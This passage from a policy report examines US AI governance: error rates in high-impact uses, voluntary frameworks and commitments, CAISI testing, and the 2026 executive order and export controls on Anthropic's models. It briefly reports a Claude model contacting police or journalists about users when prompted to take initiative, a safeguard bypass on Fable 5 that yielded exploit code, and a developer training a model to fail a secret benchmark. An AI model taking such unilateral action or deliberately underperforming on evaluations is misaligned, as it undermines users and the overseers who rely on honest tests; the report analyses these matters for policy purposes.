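| Advising hospital staff | Yes, if the output is a principal basis for diagnosis or treatment | All seven minimum practices, and the supplier may also need FDA authorisation |

A press officer can correct a clumsy sentence in an AI-drafted press release before anyone else sees it. But whether an error counts as a safety risk depends on what the release is for, because one that tells patients how to take a recalled drug could affect their health.

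Whether a model that sorts claims is high-impact depends largely on what the sorting does. If the model only sends each claim to the right office, the department could reasonably decide that it is not high-impact. But if it labels claims "approve" or "refuse" and staff usually follow those labels, its output is hard to describe as anything but a principal basis for the decisions.

#### A 2% error rate

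If the model sorts 2% of claims wrongly, it will make 2,000 mistakes in 100,000 claims. Suppose 70,000 of the claims are valid and the error rate is the same for valid and invalid claims. The model will mark 1,400 valid claims for refusal and 600 invalid ones for approval. If staff follow its recommendations and one in five of the wrongly refused people appeals successfully, 1,120 people will still go without money they are owed.

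A 2% error rate looks worse when a model is used to find something rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a fraud detector with that error rate will catch 980 of them, but it will also flag 1,980 of the 99,000 honest claims. About two-thirds of the claims it flags will be honest, even though it classifies 98% of all claims correctly.

An average can also hide much worse results for one group. The model might make mistakes on 12% of 5,000 translated claims and about 1.5% of the rest. The overall error rate would still be 2%, but people who needed a translation would be about eight times as likely as others to face an error.

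The department might still be right to use the model. OMB requires agencies to compare the expected benefits with their existing processes, and if staff had been getting 3% of claims wrong, the model would prevent 1,000 mistakes. The department would first need a good estimate of the model's error rate. If it tested the model on 2,000 past claims and found 40 errors, the usual margin of error would put the true rate between about 1.4% and 2.6%.

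Human review would catch some of the mistakes, but spending six minutes on each of 100,000 claims would take 10,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for five people. The reviewers would also have to stay alert while agreeing with the model 49 times out of 50.

The risk from a 2% error rate in the hospitals depends on what the errors are, since a single wrong dose could kill a patient, while two thousand wrong room numbers would be a nuisance. The supplier's position under device law would depend partly on whether it marketed the model for diagnosis and whether staff could check the basis for its advice. A private hospital using the same product would be subject to the same device law but not to OMB's rules.

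### General-purpose models

The model's developer may have millions of customers and cannot map every setting in which they will use the model. The department knows its own three uses but cannot inspect the model. OMB allows an agency in that position to send questions to the AI service and study the answers, or to give the supplier test data and receive the results. Either method could produce a useful estimate of the error rate on claims, but neither would reliably reveal poisoned training data.

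One response is to regulate AI by use, sector by sector. A bipartisan House task force supported this approach in December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sector regulators know which errors matter in their fields and often already have the powers they need. They can restrict a dangerous use without burdening harmless ones, as California did when it kept Waymo off freeways but allowed it on city streets. A general rule for language models could not sensibly set the same acceptable error rate for press releases and drug doses.

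Sector rules work less well when a product has no obvious sector. Several regulators each cover part of what a chatbot does when people use it for company, advice and homework, but none covers all of it. Customers may also have to repeat each other's work. If 500 organisations use a model with the same hidden fault, each must find it separately, while the developer could find and fix it once for everyone.

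Supporters of rules on models can also point to harm that occurs before a model has customers. When the 2026 break-ins happened during testing, a hospital or transport regulator would have had nothing to inspect. The danger of a model helping with a biological weapon also falls outside any one sector. The developer is usually the only party that has seen the training data and run the early tests, and that can change the model before release.

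Rules on models need a way to decide which models they cover, and the available measures are crude. Narayanan and Kapoor say that policymakers chose the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations "rather arbitrarily". The threshold can exclude a model that could do serious damage in the wrong setting and include one used mostly for harmless work. The Congressional Research Service reports that opponents of new regulation argue that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, and that some analysts favour a mixture of targeted rules for different technologies and uses.

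Such a mixture would still depend on the developer and customer sharing information. If the supplier replaced the language model, the department's estimate of a 2% error rate would no longer be reliable, even if the department itself had changed nothing. OMB expects agencies to reassess a system after a significant modification, but its memorandum does not bind the supplier. A medical device maker is legally required to plan for such changes or return to the FDA. For the claims system, the department would need a contract that requires the supplier to notify it of changes.

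## Why would a company follow a voluntary framework, and do companies do so?

Companies often follow a voluntary framework because a customer, an insurer or a judge may later ask whether they did. The supplier of the claims-sorting model has no general legal duty to use the AI RMF, but using it could help win the department's contract. The main study of voluntary promises looked at 16 companies that had made commitments to the White House and found that, on average, they had published evidence of meeting 53% of the study's criteria. Far less is known about whether keeping such promises reduces harm.

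### The case for voluntary frameworks

Most of the people who best understand advanced models work for the companies that build them. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands". According to the report, four technology companies expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025, while CAISI received between $10 million and $20 million. An agency with so few resources could easily require the wrong test. Under a voluntary framework, a company's engineers can change the test when they learn it is a poor one.

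Rules can also go out of date. Nabil (2025), in *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance*, told the White House that a statutory list of high-risk uses would rest on "a static understanding of risks". Nabil works for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which favours light regulation. He also argues that such lists are too coarse, since a program that controls operations in a nuclear plant is far more dangerous than one that looks for scratches on the walls. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules gives this view some support, because the technical standards were not ready by the legal deadline.

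Small companies may gain the most from flexible guidance. A $200,000 compliance assessment would cost a company with $2 million in annual revenue 10% of that revenue, but would cost one with $2 billion only 0.01%. Egan and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which more than half of European technology stakeholders said that EU privacy and AI laws had made it harder to start and expand companies. The survey measured opinion, and Europe's technology companies have other problems too, including losing researchers to better-paid American jobs.

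Supporters add that existing law covers many harms. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether or not it uses AI. Nabil wants sector regulators to apply such laws to AI, using a common set of principles. This argument is stronger for familiar harms than for new ones, and many existing laws give victims a remedy only after they have been harmed.

Another advantage of voluntary measures, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, is that companies can aim for something other than the lowest legal risk. If a rule required 300 test X-rays, a company might use exactly 300. Without the rule, it could try several testing methods and keep the best, though it could also skip testing. Wang and colleagues found little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory measures work better, because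 most AI policies are recent.

Few of these arguments support leaving everything to companies. Nabil wants Congress to put the common principles into law and warns that the lack of a coherent approach could increase misuse. Egan and colleagues think that "a purely market-driven approach will soon prove inadequate" for national security and want the government to prepare a plan for mandatory testing.

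### Customers, insurers, reputation and courts

A customer can make a voluntary practice enforceable by writing it into a contract. A hospital that buys the pneumonia program could demand the test results and the right to inspect the company's records. Federal agencies have a particular reason to ask for such information, because they need it to assess their own high-impact uses. They are also valuable customers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded leading AI companies $200 million contracts, according to Egan and colleagues.

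This works best for buyers with bargaining power. A large hospital group can negotiate, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Patients are not party to the contract, so they depend on the hospital to ask the right questions.

An insurer could charge a company less for following a framework, or refuse to cover AI at a company that does not. Insurers do something similar with fire sprinklers, but they have decades of claims showing how much sprinklers reduce losses. Without comparable records for AI, an insurer has little basis for setting a discount. Insurers also keep most of their terms private, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much pressure they apply.

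A voluntary commitment can improve a company's reputation, or damage it if the company appears to fall short. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Google agreed to report publicly on what its systems could do and how outsiders had helped assess their risks. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it took three weeks to publish a brief summary and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. Egan and colleagues report that 60 British parliamentarians criticised the delay.

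Anthropic, by contrast, attracted criticism for disclosing that Claude Opus 4, when given prompts that encouraged initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Other companies' models behaved similarly in later tests. A developer that looks for problems and publishes them can therefore seem more dangerous than one that keeps quiet. Legal risk can also discourage developers from looking for problems. Egan and colleagues mention a developer whose lawyers reportedly advised it not to work with the government on assessments of chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation.

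Courts can give a voluntary standard some legal weight. Negligence cases usually depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and either side can cite a published standard as evidence. Following the standard helps a defendant but does not guarantee success. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owners of these two responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a court could find the maker of the X-ray program careless even though it had followed the AI RMF.

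### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour gives companies more certainty by protecting them from liability if they followed a named standard. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, contains a limited one. The act bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or unlawfully discriminating against them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* or another recognised framework.

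The defence gives companies only a modest reason to adopt NIST's guidance. A company that discovers a violation through red-team testing can use the defence without following any framework, and a company with no harmful intent has little to fear from most of the bans. The defence also applies only to claims under the act, so it would not stop an injured person from suing for negligence. The act refers to the latest version of the profile, so a revision by NIST could change what Texas expects without a vote in the state legislature.

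Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given the AI RMF a similar role. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that the act recognised the framework, along with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. No company used that defence, because Governor Jared Polis signed a law repealing and replacing the act on 14 May 2026, before it was due to take effect on 30 June.

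The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that Colorado's new law drops the requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments, along with the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies will instead have to tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, such as those on jobs, loans or housing. Anyone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and possibly get a human review. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

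Frameworks may still matter in Colorado as evidence. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will use them to demonstrate reasonable care. Complying with the new law is not a defence under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

The new law also gives developers a reason to document what their products are for. In a discrimination claim, a developer is liable only if the customer used the system as intended and the system materially contributed to the violation. If a lender bought software for ranking loan applicants and used it to choose tenants, the developer would not be liable unless its documents covered that use. This encourages developers to write clear instructions, but also to describe their products narrowly, in terms similar to the "defined conditions" in NIST's definition of safety.

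### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which contains the original text, calls the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not cancel the commitments.

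Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4 without having to test it under the first commitment. The September version instead compared each new model with the same company's most advanced one.

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the commitments. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company received a point for an indicator only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

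| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team testing | 3 | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

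All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models, but only five reported their safety evaluations. Seven had published evidence of internal red-team tests and eight of external ones, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had covered all the risks listed in the commitment. The score for marking AI-generated content was high partly because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%.

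Anyone who steals a model's weights, or parameters, can run the model without its developer's controls. Protecting weights was the weakest area Wang and colleagues scored, whether the average is the 17% in their summary or the 23% in their results. The two figures differ because the results table gives Palantir full marks, while the text lists it among the companies that scored zero. Changing Palantir's score to zero lowers the average for protecting weights from 23% to 17% but barely changes the overall average.

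#### The limits of the study

A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some commitments were also a poor fit for some signatories. For example, a company that mostly builds products on other companies' AI models may have few model weights of its own to protect.

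A company can also earn a point without behaving well overall. Meta received one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment was so vague that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

The scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because there is no comparison with what the companies would have done without them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%. These are largely the same result, since the forum's six members are six of the seven July signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. The forum may have helped its members,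 or large developers with safety teams may have been more likely to join it.

### Later commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

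The frameworks of the other 12 vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which may be natural for such a young field. More seriously, many promises were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

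*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that developers also revise their safety policies unilaterally, and argues that competition weakens these policies because a company that spends less on safety can undercut its rivals. A company may have a good reason to revise its policy, such as replacing a test that no longer works, but customers who relied on the old policy have no say in the change.

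OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI made the latest promises on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Fixed dates make these promises easier to check than those of 2023. The public could learn whether a company has hired an auditor, but would learn little about its safety unless the auditor's findings were also published.

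### CAISI's agreements with developers

Some companies have gone beyond general promises and agreed to let CAISI test their models. Its predecessor signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed, and CAISI renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

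Under these agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do research with the developers. Companies often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can then measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide, such as whether a model can correctly explain how to make a toxin. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

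Companies also gain from this, because government experts have secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that companies cannot obtain themselves. According to Egan and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that working with CAISI and its British counterpart helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* presents protecting the private sector from security risks, including malicious hackers, as a main purpose of the work.

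The public sees only part of the results. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released, but NIST's announcement gave only the total. Publishing a detailed report on a dangerous ability could help someone use it, but keeping results secret means that a customer cannot tell whether CAISI found a serious problem or whether the developer fixed it.

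NIST's announcement included no terms for withdrawal. CAISI cannot make a company take part, so a developer that ended its agreement would have no general legal duty to continue testing. Egan and colleagues warned in 2025 that participation was uneven and that the arrangements "could end". A company might still hesitate to leave because the government is a valuable customer and put pressure on model releases in 2026.

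Companies also need to trust CAISI with some of their most valuable secrets. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about CAISI's independence. If developers thought political appointees could influence the results, they might share less. Customers would also have less reason to rely on a favourable result.

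### Standards written with industry

Companies may find a standard easier to follow if they helped write it. But the private bodies that usually draft American technical standards can take years to reach broad agreement. Many of the people AI affects, and many specialists who study its effects, never take part in the drafting.

NIST is trying to address both problems with its "zero drafts" project. It asks the public which topics need a standard, publishes a concept paper on each topic it chooses, and revises a full draft in response to comments. It then submits the draft to a standards body, which can change or reject it. The standards body can start from a detailed text, and people who could not attend its meetings can comment by email before formal negotiations begin. Large companies still have an advantage because they can pay staff to follow the whole process.

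The first of the pilot's two topics is public documentation of models and datasets. NIST released a full draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. The draft lists the information that developers should or could publish, which might reduce the vagueness that Wang and colleagues criticised. If every developer filled in the same fields, a customer could quickly see what one had left out.

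The second topic is test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST has published an outline for a general approach to TEVV that will not focus on specific test methods. As with the AI RMF, each organisation would define its own requirements and objectives.

Either standard would be voluntary. Unlike the EU's harmonised standards, neither would give companies a legal presumption of compliance unless a law or regulator recognised it.

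### Evidence that the AI RMF reduces harm

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes the AI RMF as "widely adopted", but adoption is hard to measure. NIST keeps no register of users, and a company can say it uses the framework whether it has read it once or rebuilt its whole approval process. Surveys of adoption combine these cases, and many come from vendors of compliance software or advice, who benefit if adoption looks common or urgent. Even an accurate survey of what companies do would not show whether fewer people get hurt.

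No published study appears to have measured whether organisations that adopt the AI RMF cause less harm than similar ones that do not. The closest evidence is a simulation in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026), in which the language model GPT-5.5 played four roles at a lender, from a senior executive to the person in charge of a single AI system. In each role, the model used the AI RMF to respond to a problem, such as an apparent racial disparity in loans. A language model then scored the 120 responses.

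Every response showed a good understanding of the role and turned the framework into suitable tasks. But only 57 would have improved governance, meaning how the organisation made decisions or corrected mistakes, and only 22 included a plausible way to reduce risk. Authority made the biggest difference. All 30 responses from the senior executive would have improved governance, compared with three of the 30 from the person in charge of the system. That person might notice a problem first but often lacked the power to stop the system or pay for a repair.

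The type of AI also mattered. Seventeen of 60 responses plausibly reduced risk when the AI was a conventional model that scored loan applicants, compared with five of 60 when it was a language model that assisted the lender's staff. Managers could check the scoring model's numbers and thresholds, but the assistant's risks depended more on how much the staff relied on it.

The simulation used no real lenders and measured no actual harm, and Simons and Broniatowski did not intend it to predict how real staff would behave. It does give researchers a hypothesis to test in real organisations, that the AI RMF works better where the people who find problems can reach someone with the power to fix them.

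Two difficulties would complicate a study of real outcomes. Careful organisations are more likely to adopt a framework, so they might have fewer accidents even if the framework did nothing. Adopters may also look harder for mistakes. Suppose one hospital adopts the AI RMF, makes 40 serious errors with AI in a year and detects 75% of them. A similar hospital without the framework makes 80 and detects 25%. The first hospital will report 30 errors and the second only 20, although the second made twice as many. Researchers would need to check a sample of cases at both hospitals themselves, ideally before and after the first one adopted the framework.

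## Is the testing of frontier models under the 2026 executive order voluntary?

Executive Order 14409 does not require any company to let the government test its models. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. A Commerce official later told Congress that the department had tools to limit the spread of models if companies did not follow the order's process. The testing is therefore voluntary in law, but a large American developer that refused it would take a serious commercial risk.

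### The steps in Section 3

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a scheme for frontier models. It has four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model they are still building.
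3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The partners get early access so they can protect critical infrastructure. The Brennan Center (2026) points out that a model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal shut them down. If the hospital's security firm gets the model first, it can fix the flaws before criminals have the same abilities.

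The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. For example, a developer might give the government access on 1 March and the partners access on 31 March. The order does not limit how long the partners' stage can last or require the developer to release the model to the public afterwards.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

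### Changes from the May draft

Trump had planned to sign a version of the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. The leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* already contained the disclaimer about licensing. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that a review could slow American companies in their race with China, and that a voluntary scheme might become mandatory. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. Lawfare called the abandoned measure "about as mild an intervention" as a serious response to the risk could be.

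The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed order allows 30. Trump also added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult. The draft had named only the director of NIST, who works under the secretary.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

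Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

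The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

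Citing its own tests, Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration said Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June by allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had turned it off. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

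*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to Lutnick's conditions, which were to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### The legal basis for the controls

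The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether the letter was lawful. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's code or weights. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing, which works in a similar way, as a service outside the rules.

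Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because a rival can train its own model on millions of Fable 5's answers. The essay counters that the rules on releases to foreigners exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can reconstruct the source code from it. Lutnick had also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although his letter applied to people of every foreign nationality. The essay concludes that the legal basis "appears novel and uncertain".

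No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used the models, sued on 23 June to have the directive cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that the company dropped the case after access returned. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, which would have to comply or risk penalties while it challenged the letter in court.

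### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned a general launch of its GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The company said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

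The administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI had received a request, while Anthropic had received an order with penalties attached, but both companies waited for officials before giving the public access.

### A framework the public cannot read

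Neither company was yet taking part in the order's framework, because officials had not finished writing it. A White House official confirmed that it was complete on 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, officials explained it to invited companies and said they would not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order never required publication.

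Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log everyone who used them. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version.

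The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, though The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials might add them later. The exclusion is odd from a safety standpoint because testing before release matters more for an open model. Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off within hours, but no developer can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. However, the strongest open models are Chinese, and a framework for American developers would not stop their release.

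Secrecy could also keep American companies from taking part. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that firms left out of the briefings will not join a scheme they know too little about. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

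The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them and escape designation. That reason does not apply to the rules on who can take part, how officials choose partners or what happens when a company disagrees with them.

### What a company loses by refusing

Under the order itself, a company that refuses testing loses only the benefits of taking part: the government's findings about its model and a say in who gets early access. The order contains no fine and gives the government no power to block a release.

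A company might also reasonably decide that the review isn't worth the risk of exposing details about its model. The Congressional Research Service notes that participants may face probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results. Hackers could target the federal systems that hold these details.

The strongest evidence that developers could face consequences for refusing comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies now know it could use them on a developer that bypasses the order's process, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said that the letter to Anthropic, unlike an ordinary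 licence application, had not needed review by other departments.

Such controls could do a company great damage. They would cut off its foreign customers, and perhaps its American ones too if it could not tell the two apart. They would also affect its research. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, estimates in *Under the Radar* (2026) that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. A company under a letter like Anthropic's would have to keep those researchers away from its own best model.

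TechTarget doubts that the review will be voluntary in practice for companies bidding for federal contracts. A dispute between Anthropic and a federal buyer had already escalated earlier in 2026, when the Defense Department designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes.

The pressure differs from one developer to another.

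| Developer | Likely cost of refusing |
|---|---|
| Large American company with closed models | Possible export controls, weaker relations with a major customer, and no early findings from the government |
| Small American company with closed models | Little at present, since officials may not have invited it |
| American company with open models | None under the framework unless officials extend it |
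| Chinese company | None under the framework, though the United States could restrict its models in other ways |

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that". The framework therefore puts most pressure on the companies that already cooperate.

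Kessler's warning is still unconfirmed. Anthropic's case does not show what happens to a company that refuses, because no framework existed in June for it to refuse. Anthropic had also worked with the American government and the UK AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Its experience instead gives developers reason to worry that cooperation may not protect them from a sudden order.

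### Collaboration or licensing

The administration describes its policy as "working collaboratively with the private sector", and some evidence supports this. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Altman visited the White House to discuss the tests before officials completed them. Anthropic offered the government early access to models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. The offer built partly on almost two years of joint work. But Anthropic made it while trying to get its models back, so it does not show what the company would have done without pressure.

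Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the export controls, OpenAI's delayed launch and a framework with secret rules together amount to a licensing system in practice, though he accepts that no single step created one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime", so the criticism does not come only from Trump's political opponents.

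The export controls are hard to reconcile with the promise of a voluntary scheme, and Conner sees them as a stark contradiction of the order's disclaimer, but the wording does not rule them out. The disclaimer applies only to what Section 3 authorises, and Commerce relied on export law instead. Another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers. The disclaimer therefore does not guarantee developers freedom from all government control over releases.

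"Licensing" literally describes Anthropic's position in June, since the company needed a licence before it could serve foreign users. The term fits OpenAI less well, because that company accepted a request and no published rule required it to wait for approval. Two cases in one month also do not establish that every developer now needs permission. However, Conner has shown that officials can control the release date, which is the main effect of a licence, without the published criteria and right of appeal that licensing laws usually provide.

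Conner fears that a president could use this discretion to favour allies. Hypothetically, officials could approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, and nobody outside the process could easily detect it. He still wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic likewise says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

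In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026), Heath puts more emphasis on what large companies gain. Heath argues that the administration governs by controlling access to things others need, while avoiding ordinary rulemaking and the courts. Leading developers may welcome the arrangement because they help design the framework and choose the partners, while smaller rivals have no say. A developer and the government could even agree to limit a model to their chosen partners indefinitely.

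Heath published this analysis on 8 June, four days before the letter to Anthropic. The secret briefings in August fit Heath's theory well, but the letter fits less well because it hurt one of the leading companies that the theory expects to benefit. Discretion that helps a favoured company can later be used against it, which may be why both Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a more predictable process.

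### The case for making the tests mandatory

Rosenblat, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, thinks Trump chose the right starting point but stopped too soon. In Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), she argues that cyber capability is the easiest danger to test objectively, since a model either exploits a flaw or does not, and that an official benchmark could therefore support a legal requirement. She wrongly says the disclaimer was added after May, but the error does not affect her main point that a voluntary scheme cannot bind a reckless developer or one that stops cooperating.

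The June dispute shows that a benchmark would settle only part of the problem. Nobody disputed that Mythos 5 was very good at finding software flaws. The disagreement was about whether one way around Fable 5's safeguards was serious enough to justify withdrawing it, and there was no agreed scale for judging that. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

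- How much does it add to what an attacker could already do with other tools?
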